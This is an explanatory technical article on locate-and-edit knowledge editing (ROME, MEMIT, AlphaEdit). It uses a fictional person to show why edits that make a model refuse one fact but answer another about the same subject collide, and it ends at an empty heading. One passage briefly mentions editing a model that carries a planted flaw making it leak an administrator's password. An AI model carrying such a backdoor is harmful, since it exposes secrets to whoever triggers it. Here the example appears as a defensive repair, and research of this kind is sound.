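# Locate-and-edit knowledge editing when one subject needs opposite behaviours

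## What is knowledge editing, and when does one subject need two behaviours?

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about particular facts while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong, some go out of date, and some, such as a private person's address, are ones the developer would rather it did not give out. Retraining the model to fix a handful of them is slow and expensive. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge editing into inserting a fact the model lacks, modifying one it has, and erasing one.

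Knowledge editing overlaps with older techniques. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new examples and gives the developer little control over which facts change. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt and leaves the weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged. Unlearning only removes knowledge or abilities, whereas an edit can also add them. Locate-and-edit methods are the branch of knowledge editing that changes weights directly. Researchers find the layers that seem to hold a fact, then compute a change to a few weight matrices there, without ordinary training. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix to alter one fact. MEMIT spreads its change over several layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, is designed to do less damage to the rest of the model.

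Ada Merrin is a fictional architect who works at a firm called Acme and lives at 14 Quarry Lane. Suppose a model learned these facts from its training text. Researchers write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which gives (Ada Merrin, home address, 14 Quarry Lane), (Ada Merrin, profession, architect) and (Ada Merrin, employer, Acme). The developer wants the model to refuse questions about her address, which are sensitive queries, but still answer questions about her profession, which are benign ones. This is difficult for a locate-and-edit method because of how these models look facts up.

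### How a model gets from a name to an answer

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an unusual surname often takes several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of this research, have 48 and 28 layers respectively.

Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one position at a time: a first matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function turns some of the resulting entries up and others down, and a second matrix, the output matrix, converts the result into an update. The vector at a position is therefore a running total, usually called the hidden state:

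$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention added and $m$ is what the MLP added. The model predicts the next word from the final hidden state at the last position. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which attention mostly moves information between positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. Locate-and-edit methods rewrite the MLP's output matrix, treating it as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key.

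In these models, attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. "Ada Merrin's home address is" and "Ada Merrin's profession is" are identical up to the end of "Merrin", so the hidden state there is identical too. At that point the model has not yet processed the words that show whether the prompt asks for her address or her profession.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) examines what the hidden state contains by tracing how information flows through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It uses about 1,200 factual prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly. Its three-step account of recall underlies most discussion of these editing methods.

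Early MLP layers first enrich the hidden state at the last subject token, the final token of the name, with information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted this hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary words. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's ranking included "NFL", "football", "quarterback" and "retired", even though no question about him had appeared yet. Across prompts, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens at this position also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Deleting the updates from early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while deleting attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

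Information about the relation then reaches the last position in the prompt before information about the subject does. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, in lower layers.

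Finally, attention extracts the attribute that the relation specifies. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update at the last position had the eventual answer as its top word. That answer had ranked around 1,000th, on average, in the subject's hidden state, so the attention step selects the attribute rather than just passing along the top-ranked word.

If a model handles Ada this way, "architect", "Acme" and "Quarry Lane" are present in some form at the last token of "Merrin", and the model uses the question to select among them only later. An edit at that token affects all of them, which is the underlying cause of what researchers call key collision between edits to one subject.

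This account is incomplete because not every fact is stored in the MLPs. Geva and colleagues themselves found that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) hold subject-to-attribute links in their own weights, for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. Where recall happens also varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, recall concentrates in early attention layers, and suggests that editing methods should target attention in those models instead.

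### Causal tracing, and the dispute over it

Editing methods first targeted the last subject token because of evidence from an experiment called causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran each prompt through GPT-2 XL in three ways. A clean run of "The Space Needle is in downtown" produces "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. A corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model tends to lose the answer. A restoration run keeps the noise but puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information that mattered for the answer.

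Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name. They then tested this with ROME edits, which worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers.

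For a while, many readers took that as confirmation. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked it fact by fact instead of on average. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better at the layers where tracing found it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and compared tracing results with edit success at each layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's edit success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last.

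Hase and colleagues also tested the connection on other variants of the task, including erasing a fact instead of overwriting it, which bears directly on Ada. Knowing where a fact sits did not help more with erasure. Across all the variants and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in editing success.

They did not conclude that causal tracing is worthless. It measures where information travels during a run, but which weights are best to change to alter the output is a separate question. They think the choice of the last subject token holds up fairly well, since ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. The inference from "tracing peaks at this layer" to "edit this layer" fails, so in practice an editor has to choose the layer by trying several.

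Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can produce a given fact about it. On 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, that set averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, and the layers were often not consecutive. For roughly four facts in five, a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. To explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found, they suggest that an edit succeeds by interrupting a step the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored at that step. This seems plausible, but they did not test it by editing, and they say it is unclear whether models normally use the second set. Their method treats each layer as a unit, so it cannot show whether attention or the MLP retrieves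 the fact in Qwen.

Tracing may also mislead when researchers restore a window of several adjacent layers at once, which they often do because single layers tend to have small effects. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, and found that a ten-layer window produced two peaks, one early and one late. The late peak disappeared when the researchers restored one layer at a time. No single MLP layer then had an effect above about 0.03, although a block of early layers had a large joint effect. Because these models are of a different kind from GPT-2, the result is a reason to be careful with windows but does not refute Meng and colleagues. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same broad pattern as they did in every text-only language model it tested, with early layers active at the subject and middle-to-late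 layers active at the end of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues note, almost in passing, that locating methods tend to pick out the area related to the entity rather than the whole fact. A search for Ada's address would therefore tend to find the area related to Ada, not to her address specifically. This may be their most telling observation for editing one fact about Ada while leaving another unchanged.

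### What counts as a successful edit

Suppose a developer edits a model so that, when asked for Ada's address, it refuses or says "I don't know" instead of giving a new fact. This is a refusal edit, and researchers would judge it by three measures.

Efficacy is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the target output. Here the developer made the edit with the prompt "Ada Merrin's home address is", and the model passes if it now declines to give the address.

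Generalisation is the share of rephrased prompts on which the edit still holds. For example, the model should also refuse to complete "Ada Merrin lives at". An edit that generalises poorly works only for particular wordings.

Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the degree to which an edit leaves outputs outside its scope unchanged. If the model could name the street of Ada's colleague Jonas Pell before the edit, it should complete "Jonas Pell's home address is" the same way afterwards.

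Papers score edits differently, and the choice of scoring can make a method look better. Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, with 21,919 records that each replace a true fact with a false one. They count an edit as effective when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model doesn't produce the new object. By this scoring, ROME reached 100% efficacy, 96.4% generalisation and 75.4% locality on GPT-2 XL, compared with 78.1% locality for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on efficacy, but its locality was only 40.4%.

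CounterFact measures locality with neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. After an edit to the location of Paris, for example, it tests the model on the location of Marseille, but not on a second fact about Paris. The set also has 20,391 different subjects for its 21,919 records, so very few subjects are edited more than once. A method could therefore score perfectly on all three measures and still corrupt the model's answer about Ada's profession, or fail to hold two edits about Ada at once. The developer needs the edit to change the answer to every wording of the address question without affecting the profession question, but both kinds of prompt contain Ada's name, and ROME ties the edit to that name.

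### Three versions of the problem

"Refuse this but answer that" can mean several things, and a method that copes with one may be useless for another.

In case (a), the developer edits only the sensitive fact and expects the model to keep everything else it knows about the subject. For example, Ada makes a privacy request, asking a company to stop its model giving out her address, and the developer makes one edit. Nobody has, or wants to write, a list of all the harmless things the model can say about her. Barez and colleagues sketch a similar use of ROME on a model with a planted flaw that makes it leak an administrator's password. The edit makes the model end its output where the password would have appeared. Their survey also explains why a developer might change the weights rather than use a simpler output filter. Once a company has released a model's weights, anyone who downloads them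 can run the model without the filter. The test in case (a) is whether the model still gives the facts that no edit mentioned, such as that Ada is an architect and works at Acme.

In case (b), the developer writes two edits with opposite targets, a refusal for the address and "architect" for the profession. The benign fact may be new to the model, or it may have changed, for example if Ada has left architecture to teach. The developer may also have tried case (a), seen the profession go wrong, and want to restore it. Stating the benign answer gives the method more information than it has in case (a), but the same few matrices must now produce both a refusal and an answer for one name. The edits also protect only the facts the developer includes, so if none covers Ada's employer, that fact is as unprotected as in case (a).

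In case (c), the subject and relation stay the same but the person asking changes. A personnel officer at Acme may need Ada's address to post a contract, while an anonymous visitor to the firm's website should not get it. A developer would want this so that one model can serve both groups. Barez and colleagues describe a related approach that needs no editing, in which a system infers who a user is and adapts its answers. They cite some evidence that information about the user can make responses safer, but also note two obvious drawbacks, which are the loss of privacy and the effect on harmless users whom the system misjudges.

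For a locate-and-edit method, case (c) differs from the other two because (Ada Merrin, home address, 14 Quarry Lane) does not include who is asking. The user's role can reach the model only as more text in the prompt, usually before the question. Text before a name can alter the hidden state at the name, so an edit could in principle depend on the stated role. ROME makes this harder because it averages a subject's key over random opening text so that the edit will hold in any context. Even a model that did respond to a stated role could not verify it, since a visitor who falsely types "I work in personnel" supplies the same tokens as someone who does work there.

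## How do ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the weights?

In all three methods, the developer computes a key for the subject and searches for a value that makes the model give the wanted answer. The developer then solves an equation for an MLP output matrix that maps the key to the value while changing little else. Suppose the developer wants the model to refuse to give Ada's address, and uses the prompt "Ada Merrin's home address is" with the target "I don't know".

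### Computing the key

The key is the vector that enters the output matrix at the last token of "Merrin", after the MLP's first matrix and its nonlinear function have acted. In GPT-2 XL it has 6,400 entries. To average it over opening text, Meng and colleagues have the model generate 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens and place each one before the name:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

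Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is one of the $N$ openings, and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector at the last subject token. The relation does not appear in the formula, so edits to Ada's address and to her profession start from the same key.

### Searching for the value

The search for a value leaves the weights alone. The developer runs the model on the edit prompt, replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, and checks how probable the target has become. Gradient descent then adjusts $z$ step by step to reduce this loss:

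$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z\left[o^*\mid x_j+p\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z[\,\cdot\mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot\mid p'\,]\right)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the edit prompt, $o^*$ is the target output, and $P_z$ and $P$ are the model's predictions with and without $z$ in place. The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares predictions for a second prompt $p'$, "Ada Merrin is a", before and after the substitution. Meng and colleagues added it to limit what they call essence drift, in which the model no longer correctly predicts what kind of thing the subject is. The $z$ with the lowest loss becomes the value $v_*$.

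The KL term is the only part of the procedure that accounts for the model's other outputs about Ada, and it uses only one prompt. If the unedited model continues "Ada Merrin is a" with "Scottish architect", the term favours values that keep that continuation. The loss does not penalise a value for also changing the model's answer about her employer.

### ROME's rank-one update

ROME looks for a matrix that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the existing keys and values as closely as possible. The solution has a closed form, meaning that the developer can compute it directly without further training:

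$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$W$ is the original matrix and $\hat W$ is the edited one. The residual, $v_*-Wk_*$, is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix returns now. $C=KK^\top$ is the uncentred covariance of the existing keys, which are the columns of $K$. It measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. The update is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

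Multiplying the change by some other key $k$ gives its side effect on that key:

$$(\hat W-W)\,k=(v_*-Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The output for $k$ moves along the same line as the output for Ada, by a fraction of Ada's change that depends on how much $k$ resembles her key. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to resemblance along directions that are common in ordinary text. Suppose keys have two entries, Ada's key is (1, 1), and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the first direction is more common in ordinary text. The output for a key of (1, 0) then changes by 20% as much as Ada's, and the output for (0, 1) by 80%. Without $C$, both would change by 50%. The edit therefore falls mostly on directions that ordinary text seldom uses, which protects most other subjects. For a question about Ada's profession, the key is practically the same as $k_*$, so the fraction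 is about 1 and $C$ gives no protection.

### MEMIT's batch update

Repeated use of ROME damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it in sequence to GPT-J and found that it worked well up to 10 edits but was declining by 32. Their own method, MEMIT, gives up the demand that each new key return exactly its value. It minimises the total squared error over old and new associations together, which leads to

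$$W = W_0+(V-W_0K)\,K^\top\,(C+KK^\top)^{-1}$$

$W_0$ is the matrix before the edit and $W$ is the matrix after it. $K$ now holds the keys of the new edits, one per column, and $V$ holds the values the developer wants for them, so the columns of $V-W_0K$ are the residuals. $KK^\top$ summarises the new keys just as $C$ summarises the old ones.

The derivation rests on one assumption, that training left $W_0$ as the best least-squares fit to the old keys $K_0$ and values $V_0$. A best fit satisfies $W_0K_0K_0^\top=V_0K_0^\top$. Writing the same condition for old and new associations combined, and subtracting the first equation from it, cancels the old values and leaves

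$$(W-W_0)(C+KK^\top)=(V-W_0K)K^\top$$

The developer therefore needs only $C$, not a list of what the model knows. Nobody has the full set of old keys, so MEMIT uses $C=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, where the average is over keys from sampled text and the weight $\lambda$ is typically 15,000. With a larger $\lambda$, the edit preserves old knowledge better but writes new facts less completely.

For a single edit with key $k$, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's with the denominator $1+k^\top C^{-1}k$ instead of $k^\top C^{-1}k$, so one MEMIT update moves the output only part of the way towards the wanted value. When there were few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, with slightly lower locality, and Meng and colleagues think ROME's exact constraint is the likely reason.

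In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads its change over layers 3 to 8. The developer first searches for a vector $z$ that would produce the target if it replaced the hidden state at the last subject token in layer 8. Each edited layer $l$ then supplies a share of the gap:

$$r^{\,l}=\frac{z-h^{L}}{L-l+1}$$

Here $L$ is the last edited layer and $h^L$ is the current hidden state there. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap. The developer then recomputes the hidden states, because a change in one layer alters the keys in later ones. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and this continues up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. If every layer delivers its share, each contributes a sixth of the original gap. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that, under MEMIT's formula, the layers push in roughly the same direction but by different amounts.

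The formula for $z$ in the MEMIT paper contains only the term for the target's probability, but in practice researchers also keep the KL term. For GPT-J, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists at most 25 gradient steps, a KL weight of 0.0625, and a cap on the added vector at 0.75 times the length of the original hidden state. With that KL weight, keeping the description of the subject stable has far less influence on the optimization than producing the target.

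On GPT-J, MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact edits with 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalisation and 73.7% locality, compared with 83.5% locality for the unedited model. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures. Meng and colleagues had first removed contradictory requests, which they define as edits with the same subject and relation but different objects. That filter would keep both an edit that makes the model refuse to give Ada's address and one that sets her profession to "architect", although the matrix receives the same key for both.

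### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT minimises a single sum of the errors on new facts and old knowledge, so reducing one error can increase the other. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) is designed to avoid this trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use, which make up the null space.

To find it, they collect keys for 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia and place them in the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then split $K_0K_0^\top$ into eigenvectors, which are mutually perpendicular directions in key space. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how far the sampled keys extend along it. Fang and colleagues discard every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.01, put the remaining ones in the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and set

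$$P=\hat U\hat U^\top$$

Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps the part that lies in the unused directions and removes the rest. AlphaEdit gives every weight change the form $\Delta P$. If the sampled keys really have nothing in the unused directions, then $PK_0=0$ and

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

whatever $\Delta$ is. The matrix returns the same outputs for the sampled keys as before. Since $P$ does not depend on the edits, the developer computes it once for each edited layer and reuses it.

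AlphaEdit then chooses the change that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K-V\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The first term fits the new edits and the second keeps the change small. In the third, $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so the term penalises any change to the outputs that those edits established. With $R=V-WK$ for the residuals, the solution is

$$\Delta P=RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+KK^\top P+I)^{-1}$$

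where $I$ is the identity matrix. Earlier edits get weaker protection than the Wikipedia keys do. Fang and colleagues do not rebuild $P$ to include them, so a later edit can still change an earlier one if doing so lowers the total.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) relates the three methods through a single objective, with one weight on the new facts and another on the old knowledge. The result is an exact edit like ROME's if the weight on the new facts grows without limit, and a null-space edit like AlphaEdit's if the weight on the old knowledge does so instead. MEMIT keeps both weights finite.

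### What AlphaEdit guarantees, and for which inputs

If the null space is exact, the edited matrix returns its old output for every key in $K_0$ and every weighted sum of those keys. This guarantee applies to a single matrix, so it preserves the model's answer to a whole prompt only if it holds at every token and in every edited layer. It doesn't cover the prompt "Ada Merrin's colleague Jonas Pell lives at", even if it covers Jonas's own key, because attention can carry the altered state at "Merrin" forward to later words.

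The guarantee also cannot extend to Ada. An edit changes the output for her key only through the part of the key that $P$ keeps. If $P$ reduced her key to zero, the edit would do nothing, so an edit works only if her key is at least partly outside the protected directions. A question about her profession then goes through the same altered output as a question about her address.

AlphaEdit takes its keys from the subject token, as Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit*, so the keys do not depend on the relation. Fang and colleagues' notation can hide this, since they describe a key as encoding the subject and the relation together, which would give Ada's address and her profession separate keys.

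### Original gains and the 2026 reproduction

In the first tests of AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LLaMA 3 8B in batches of 100. Efficacy reached 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and generalisation reached 94.2%, compared with 64.7%. They reported that adding the projection improved results by an average of 36.7% across models and methods. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had nearly equal efficacy, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mainly in locality, at 75.5% compared with 63.6%.

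Locality on LLaMA 3 still dropped from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after, so the edits disturbed many facts about neighbouring subjects. This drop is consistent with the algebra, which covers those subjects only if their keys lie in the span of the sample.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran these experiments with the released code. Efficacy, generalisation and locality were close to the original figures on all three original models. Scores for generated text were lower than Fang and colleagues had reported, by 8–15% for fluency and by a factor of roughly 3 to 10 for consistency, which compares the text with a reference text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text. Replacing that code helped with the unedited models, but the edited ones still produced incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether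 the remaining problem came from the code or from the edits. This matters for a refusal edit because a model can rank "I don't know" above an address and still generate incoherent text.

Suresh and Hariharan also tested newer models. Efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B and above 90% on two small LLaMA 3.2 models, but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. The Phi-3 result may reflect a problem with the test. Before any edit, the model rated "Berlin" slightly more probable than "Paris" as the capital of France, so comparing two probabilities could show little. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state. This could well spoil the edit, because the method computes its values as if the output went straight into the hidden state. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the rescaling undermines the null-space guarantee, but that seems doubtful, since an output that the edit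 leaves unchanged is still unchanged after rescaling.

Their longest runs went to 10,000 edits, whereas Fang and colleagues had stopped at 3,000. Efficacy on CounterFact, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
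| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

This score only compares the probabilities of two objects, so guessing would give about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the shared drop at 5,000 edits happens because the null space fills up, but GPT-J's recovery is odd, and they leave open whether it is an artefact. The dip may be the artefact instead, because Liu, Liu and Li tested AlphaEdit on GPT-J with a stricter score and found 95.9% efficacy at 5,000 edits and 82.6% at 10,000. Both studies found that editing fails on LLaMA 3 8B, where Liu and colleagues made the edits one at a time and measured zero efficacy at 5,000.

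Suresh and Hariharan also measured refusals with XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse, with harmless prompts that sound unsafe, which it should answer. LLaMA 3 8B scored 0.84 before editing, stayed between 0.70 and 0.84 through 5,000 edits, and fell to 0.33 at 6,000. On an evenly split two-way test, a model that treats every prompt alike gets an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 0.33, averaged over the two classes. The score does not show whether the edited model was refusing every prompt or none. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL started near 0.4, so they had little refusal behaviour to lose. These runs edited only ordinary facts, so a model can lose its general ability to distinguish what it should refuse even when no edit targets a refusal.

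### Dependence on the key sample

Both $C$ and $P$ come from a sample of text, almost always Wikipedia. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in closed-form updates of this kind, the knowledge to be preserved affects the update only through the covariance of the sampled keys. If the sample contains little code, the method treats the directions that matter for code as unused and free to edit.

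They tested this on OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. After 2,000 MEMIT edits with a Wikipedia covariance, the model scored 35.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 14.0% on a coding test. With a covariance computed from the model's own training data, it scored 48.5% and 23.8%, though the edits were slightly weaker. Standard locality tests would miss most of this damage because they cover only facts similar to the edited ones.

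Developers can rarely get a model's training data, and later fine-tuning shifts the keys. Kwon and colleagues' method, Moir, instead generates its sample of text with the model being edited. It starts each passage from one random vocabulary token, because the usual beginning-of-text marker mostly produces assistant-style replies with openings such as "Certainly!". Generating the sample takes about two hours per model. On Qwen3 8B, after a batch of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.9% with Moir's sample and 10.9% with a Wikipedia sample.

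A better sample delays the damage but does not prevent it. With Moir, Kwon and colleagues' combined score for preserved abilities on OLMo 2 fell from 0.908 after 1,000 edits to 0.155 after 5,000. Moir also does not protect Ada's other facts. Adding her key to the sample would protect them, but only by blocking the refusal edit too.

### Leakage through an approximate null space

Even for the sampled keys, the guarantee is only approximate. *BetaEdit* (Liu et al.) points out that $K_0K_0^\top$ normally has no eigenvalue that is exactly zero, so the sampled keys have some component in every direction and the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit gets a usable $P$ by treating small eigenvalues as zero. As a result, $PK_0$ is small but not zero, and each edit slightly changes outputs that should stay fixed.

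*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) gives the weaker guarantee that remains. If the size of $PK_0$ is at most $\varepsilon$, an edit of the form $DP$ changes the preserved outputs by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of $D$. Larger edits can therefore leak more into the preserved outputs, and the leakage can add up over a sequence of edits. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA 3 8B and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projection.

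The repair, also called BetaEdit, puts MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old knowledge back into AlphaEdit's objective. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix from which it computes $P$, and recomputes $P$ only every 1,000 edits because the calculation takes a lot of compute. After 10,000 one-at-a-time CounterFact edits to LLaMA 3 8B, BetaEdit had 73.2% efficacy and AlphaEdit had 0%. BetaEdit's locality was 10.2%, down from 21.8% before editing, on a scoring rule that counts only the model's top answer. The model still works, but by that measure it has lost about half of the unrelated facts it could state before.

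Merging edits that were made separately can also break the guarantee. Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten organisations, each of which used AlphaEdit correctly on its own share. They then merged the ten weight changes with an existing rule designed for MEMIT. About 14% of the merged change, by size, lay outside the null space, and efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all the edits. A merging rule matched to AlphaEdit's formula kept the merged change within the null space and recovered most of the lost efficacy.

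Much of the decline over long sequences also seems avoidable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu et al.) derives upper bounds on how far the weights can drift. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits when a method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically when it penalises changes to them, as AlphaEdit does. The paper also gives an update that adds edits one at a time but produces the same matrix as writing them all in one batch, apart from rounding error. The bound for this update does not grow with the number of edits.

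These improvements address long lists of edits to different subjects. The analysis behind BetaEdit assumes that edits do not conflict. Liu and colleagues write that this assumption can fail when several edits target the same subject, and that their method struggles in such cases.

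## Why do edits to the same subject collide?

Two edits to one subject collide because the output matrix receives the same key for both and can return only one output per key. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) named this problem key collision in *MEMIT-Merge*.

Suppose Ada has left architecture to teach, and the developer makes two edits. One makes the model refuse "Ada Merrin's home address is", and the other makes it complete "Ada Merrin's profession is" with "teacher". The model has not yet processed the relation when it reaches the end of "Merrin", so the key there is the same for both prompts in every layer. Spreading the change over several layers, as MEMIT does, doesn't help, because an edit to one layer changes the next layer's keys in the same way for both prompts.

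### What MEMIT writes when two edits share a key

Let $k$ be the shared key, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the residuals, which are the changes in output that the refusal and the new profession need. The key matrix $K$ then has two identical columns, so $KK^\top=2kk^\top$. The product of the residuals and the keys is $(r_1+r_2)k^\top$. Putting both into MEMIT's formula gives the weight change

$$\Delta=(r_1+r_2)\,k^\top\,(C+2kk^\top)^{-1}$$

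The residuals now appear only as a sum, so the update has lost the information about which one belongs to which question. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, simplifies the rest:

$$k^\top(C+2kk^\top)^{-1}=\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{1+2s},\qquad s=k^\top C^{-1}k$$

Multiplying the weight change by $k$ then gives the change in output for Ada's key:

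$$\Delta k=(r_1+r_2)\,\frac{s}{1+2s}$$

$s$ is larger when the key points in directions that are rare in ordinary text. With MEMIT's covariance, the average of $s$ over the sampled keys equals the number of entries in a key divided by the weight $\lambda$. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries and $\lambda$ is typically 15,000, so the average is about 1.1. $s$ is probably higher for rare names.

Take $s=2$ and outputs with two entries. The refusal needs $r_1=(4,0)$ and the new profession needs $r_2=(0,4)$. The update moves the output by

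$$(4,4)\times\frac{2}{5}=(1.6,\,1.6)$$

for both questions. If the developer makes only the refusal edit, the factor is $s/(1+s)=2/3$, and the output moves by (2.67, 0). Before any edit, the output is 4 units from the value that produces the refusal. The single edit reduces that distance to 1.33, while the joint edit leaves it at 2.88.

Giving less weight to old knowledge raises $s$. As $s$ grows, the single edit's output approaches its target, but the joint edit approaches (2, 2), the average of the two residuals, which is 2.83 units from either target. With $n$ edits on one key, the change is the sum of all the residuals times $s/(1+ns)$, so each edit contributes less than $1/n$ of its own residual.

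If the residuals are exact opposites, their sum is zero and the update changes nothing. Two real edits are unlikely to cancel completely, but they will cancel partly wherever one strengthens a feature of Ada's hidden state that the other weakens.

A developer might also add a benign edit to protect a fact the model already knows, such as Ada's employer. Because the model already gives that answer, $r_2$ is close to zero, and the update moves the output by (1.6, 0) instead of (2.67, 0). The added edit weakens the refusal by 40%, but the employer question still receives all of the remaining shift, so the employer fact gets no separate protection.

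Making the edits one after the other changes the result but doesn't remove the conflict. ROME requires the matrix to return exactly the new value, so the second edit replaces the first at that key. With MEMIT, suppose the developer computes both values on the original model. The refusal edit moves the output by (2.67, 0). The second edit then covers two-thirds of the gap to (0, 4), so the total change is (0.89, 2.67) and only a third of the refusal edit's effect remains. In practice, the developer would search for the second value on the already edited model. That search starts from the current hidden state, so more of the refusal might survive, but the loss doesn't reward keeping it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect, in which later edits disturb earlier ones because the key depends only on the subject.

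*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) attributes much of the problem to $C$, arguing that it distorts same-subject edits so that they generalise poorly. In the collision above, $C$ affects only $s$, so it changes the size of the change but not its direction, which is always $r_1+r_2$. The covariance could still matter for rephrased prompts, whose keys differ slightly from the edited one, because it determines how much of the change reaches them.

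### Keys that are nearly equal

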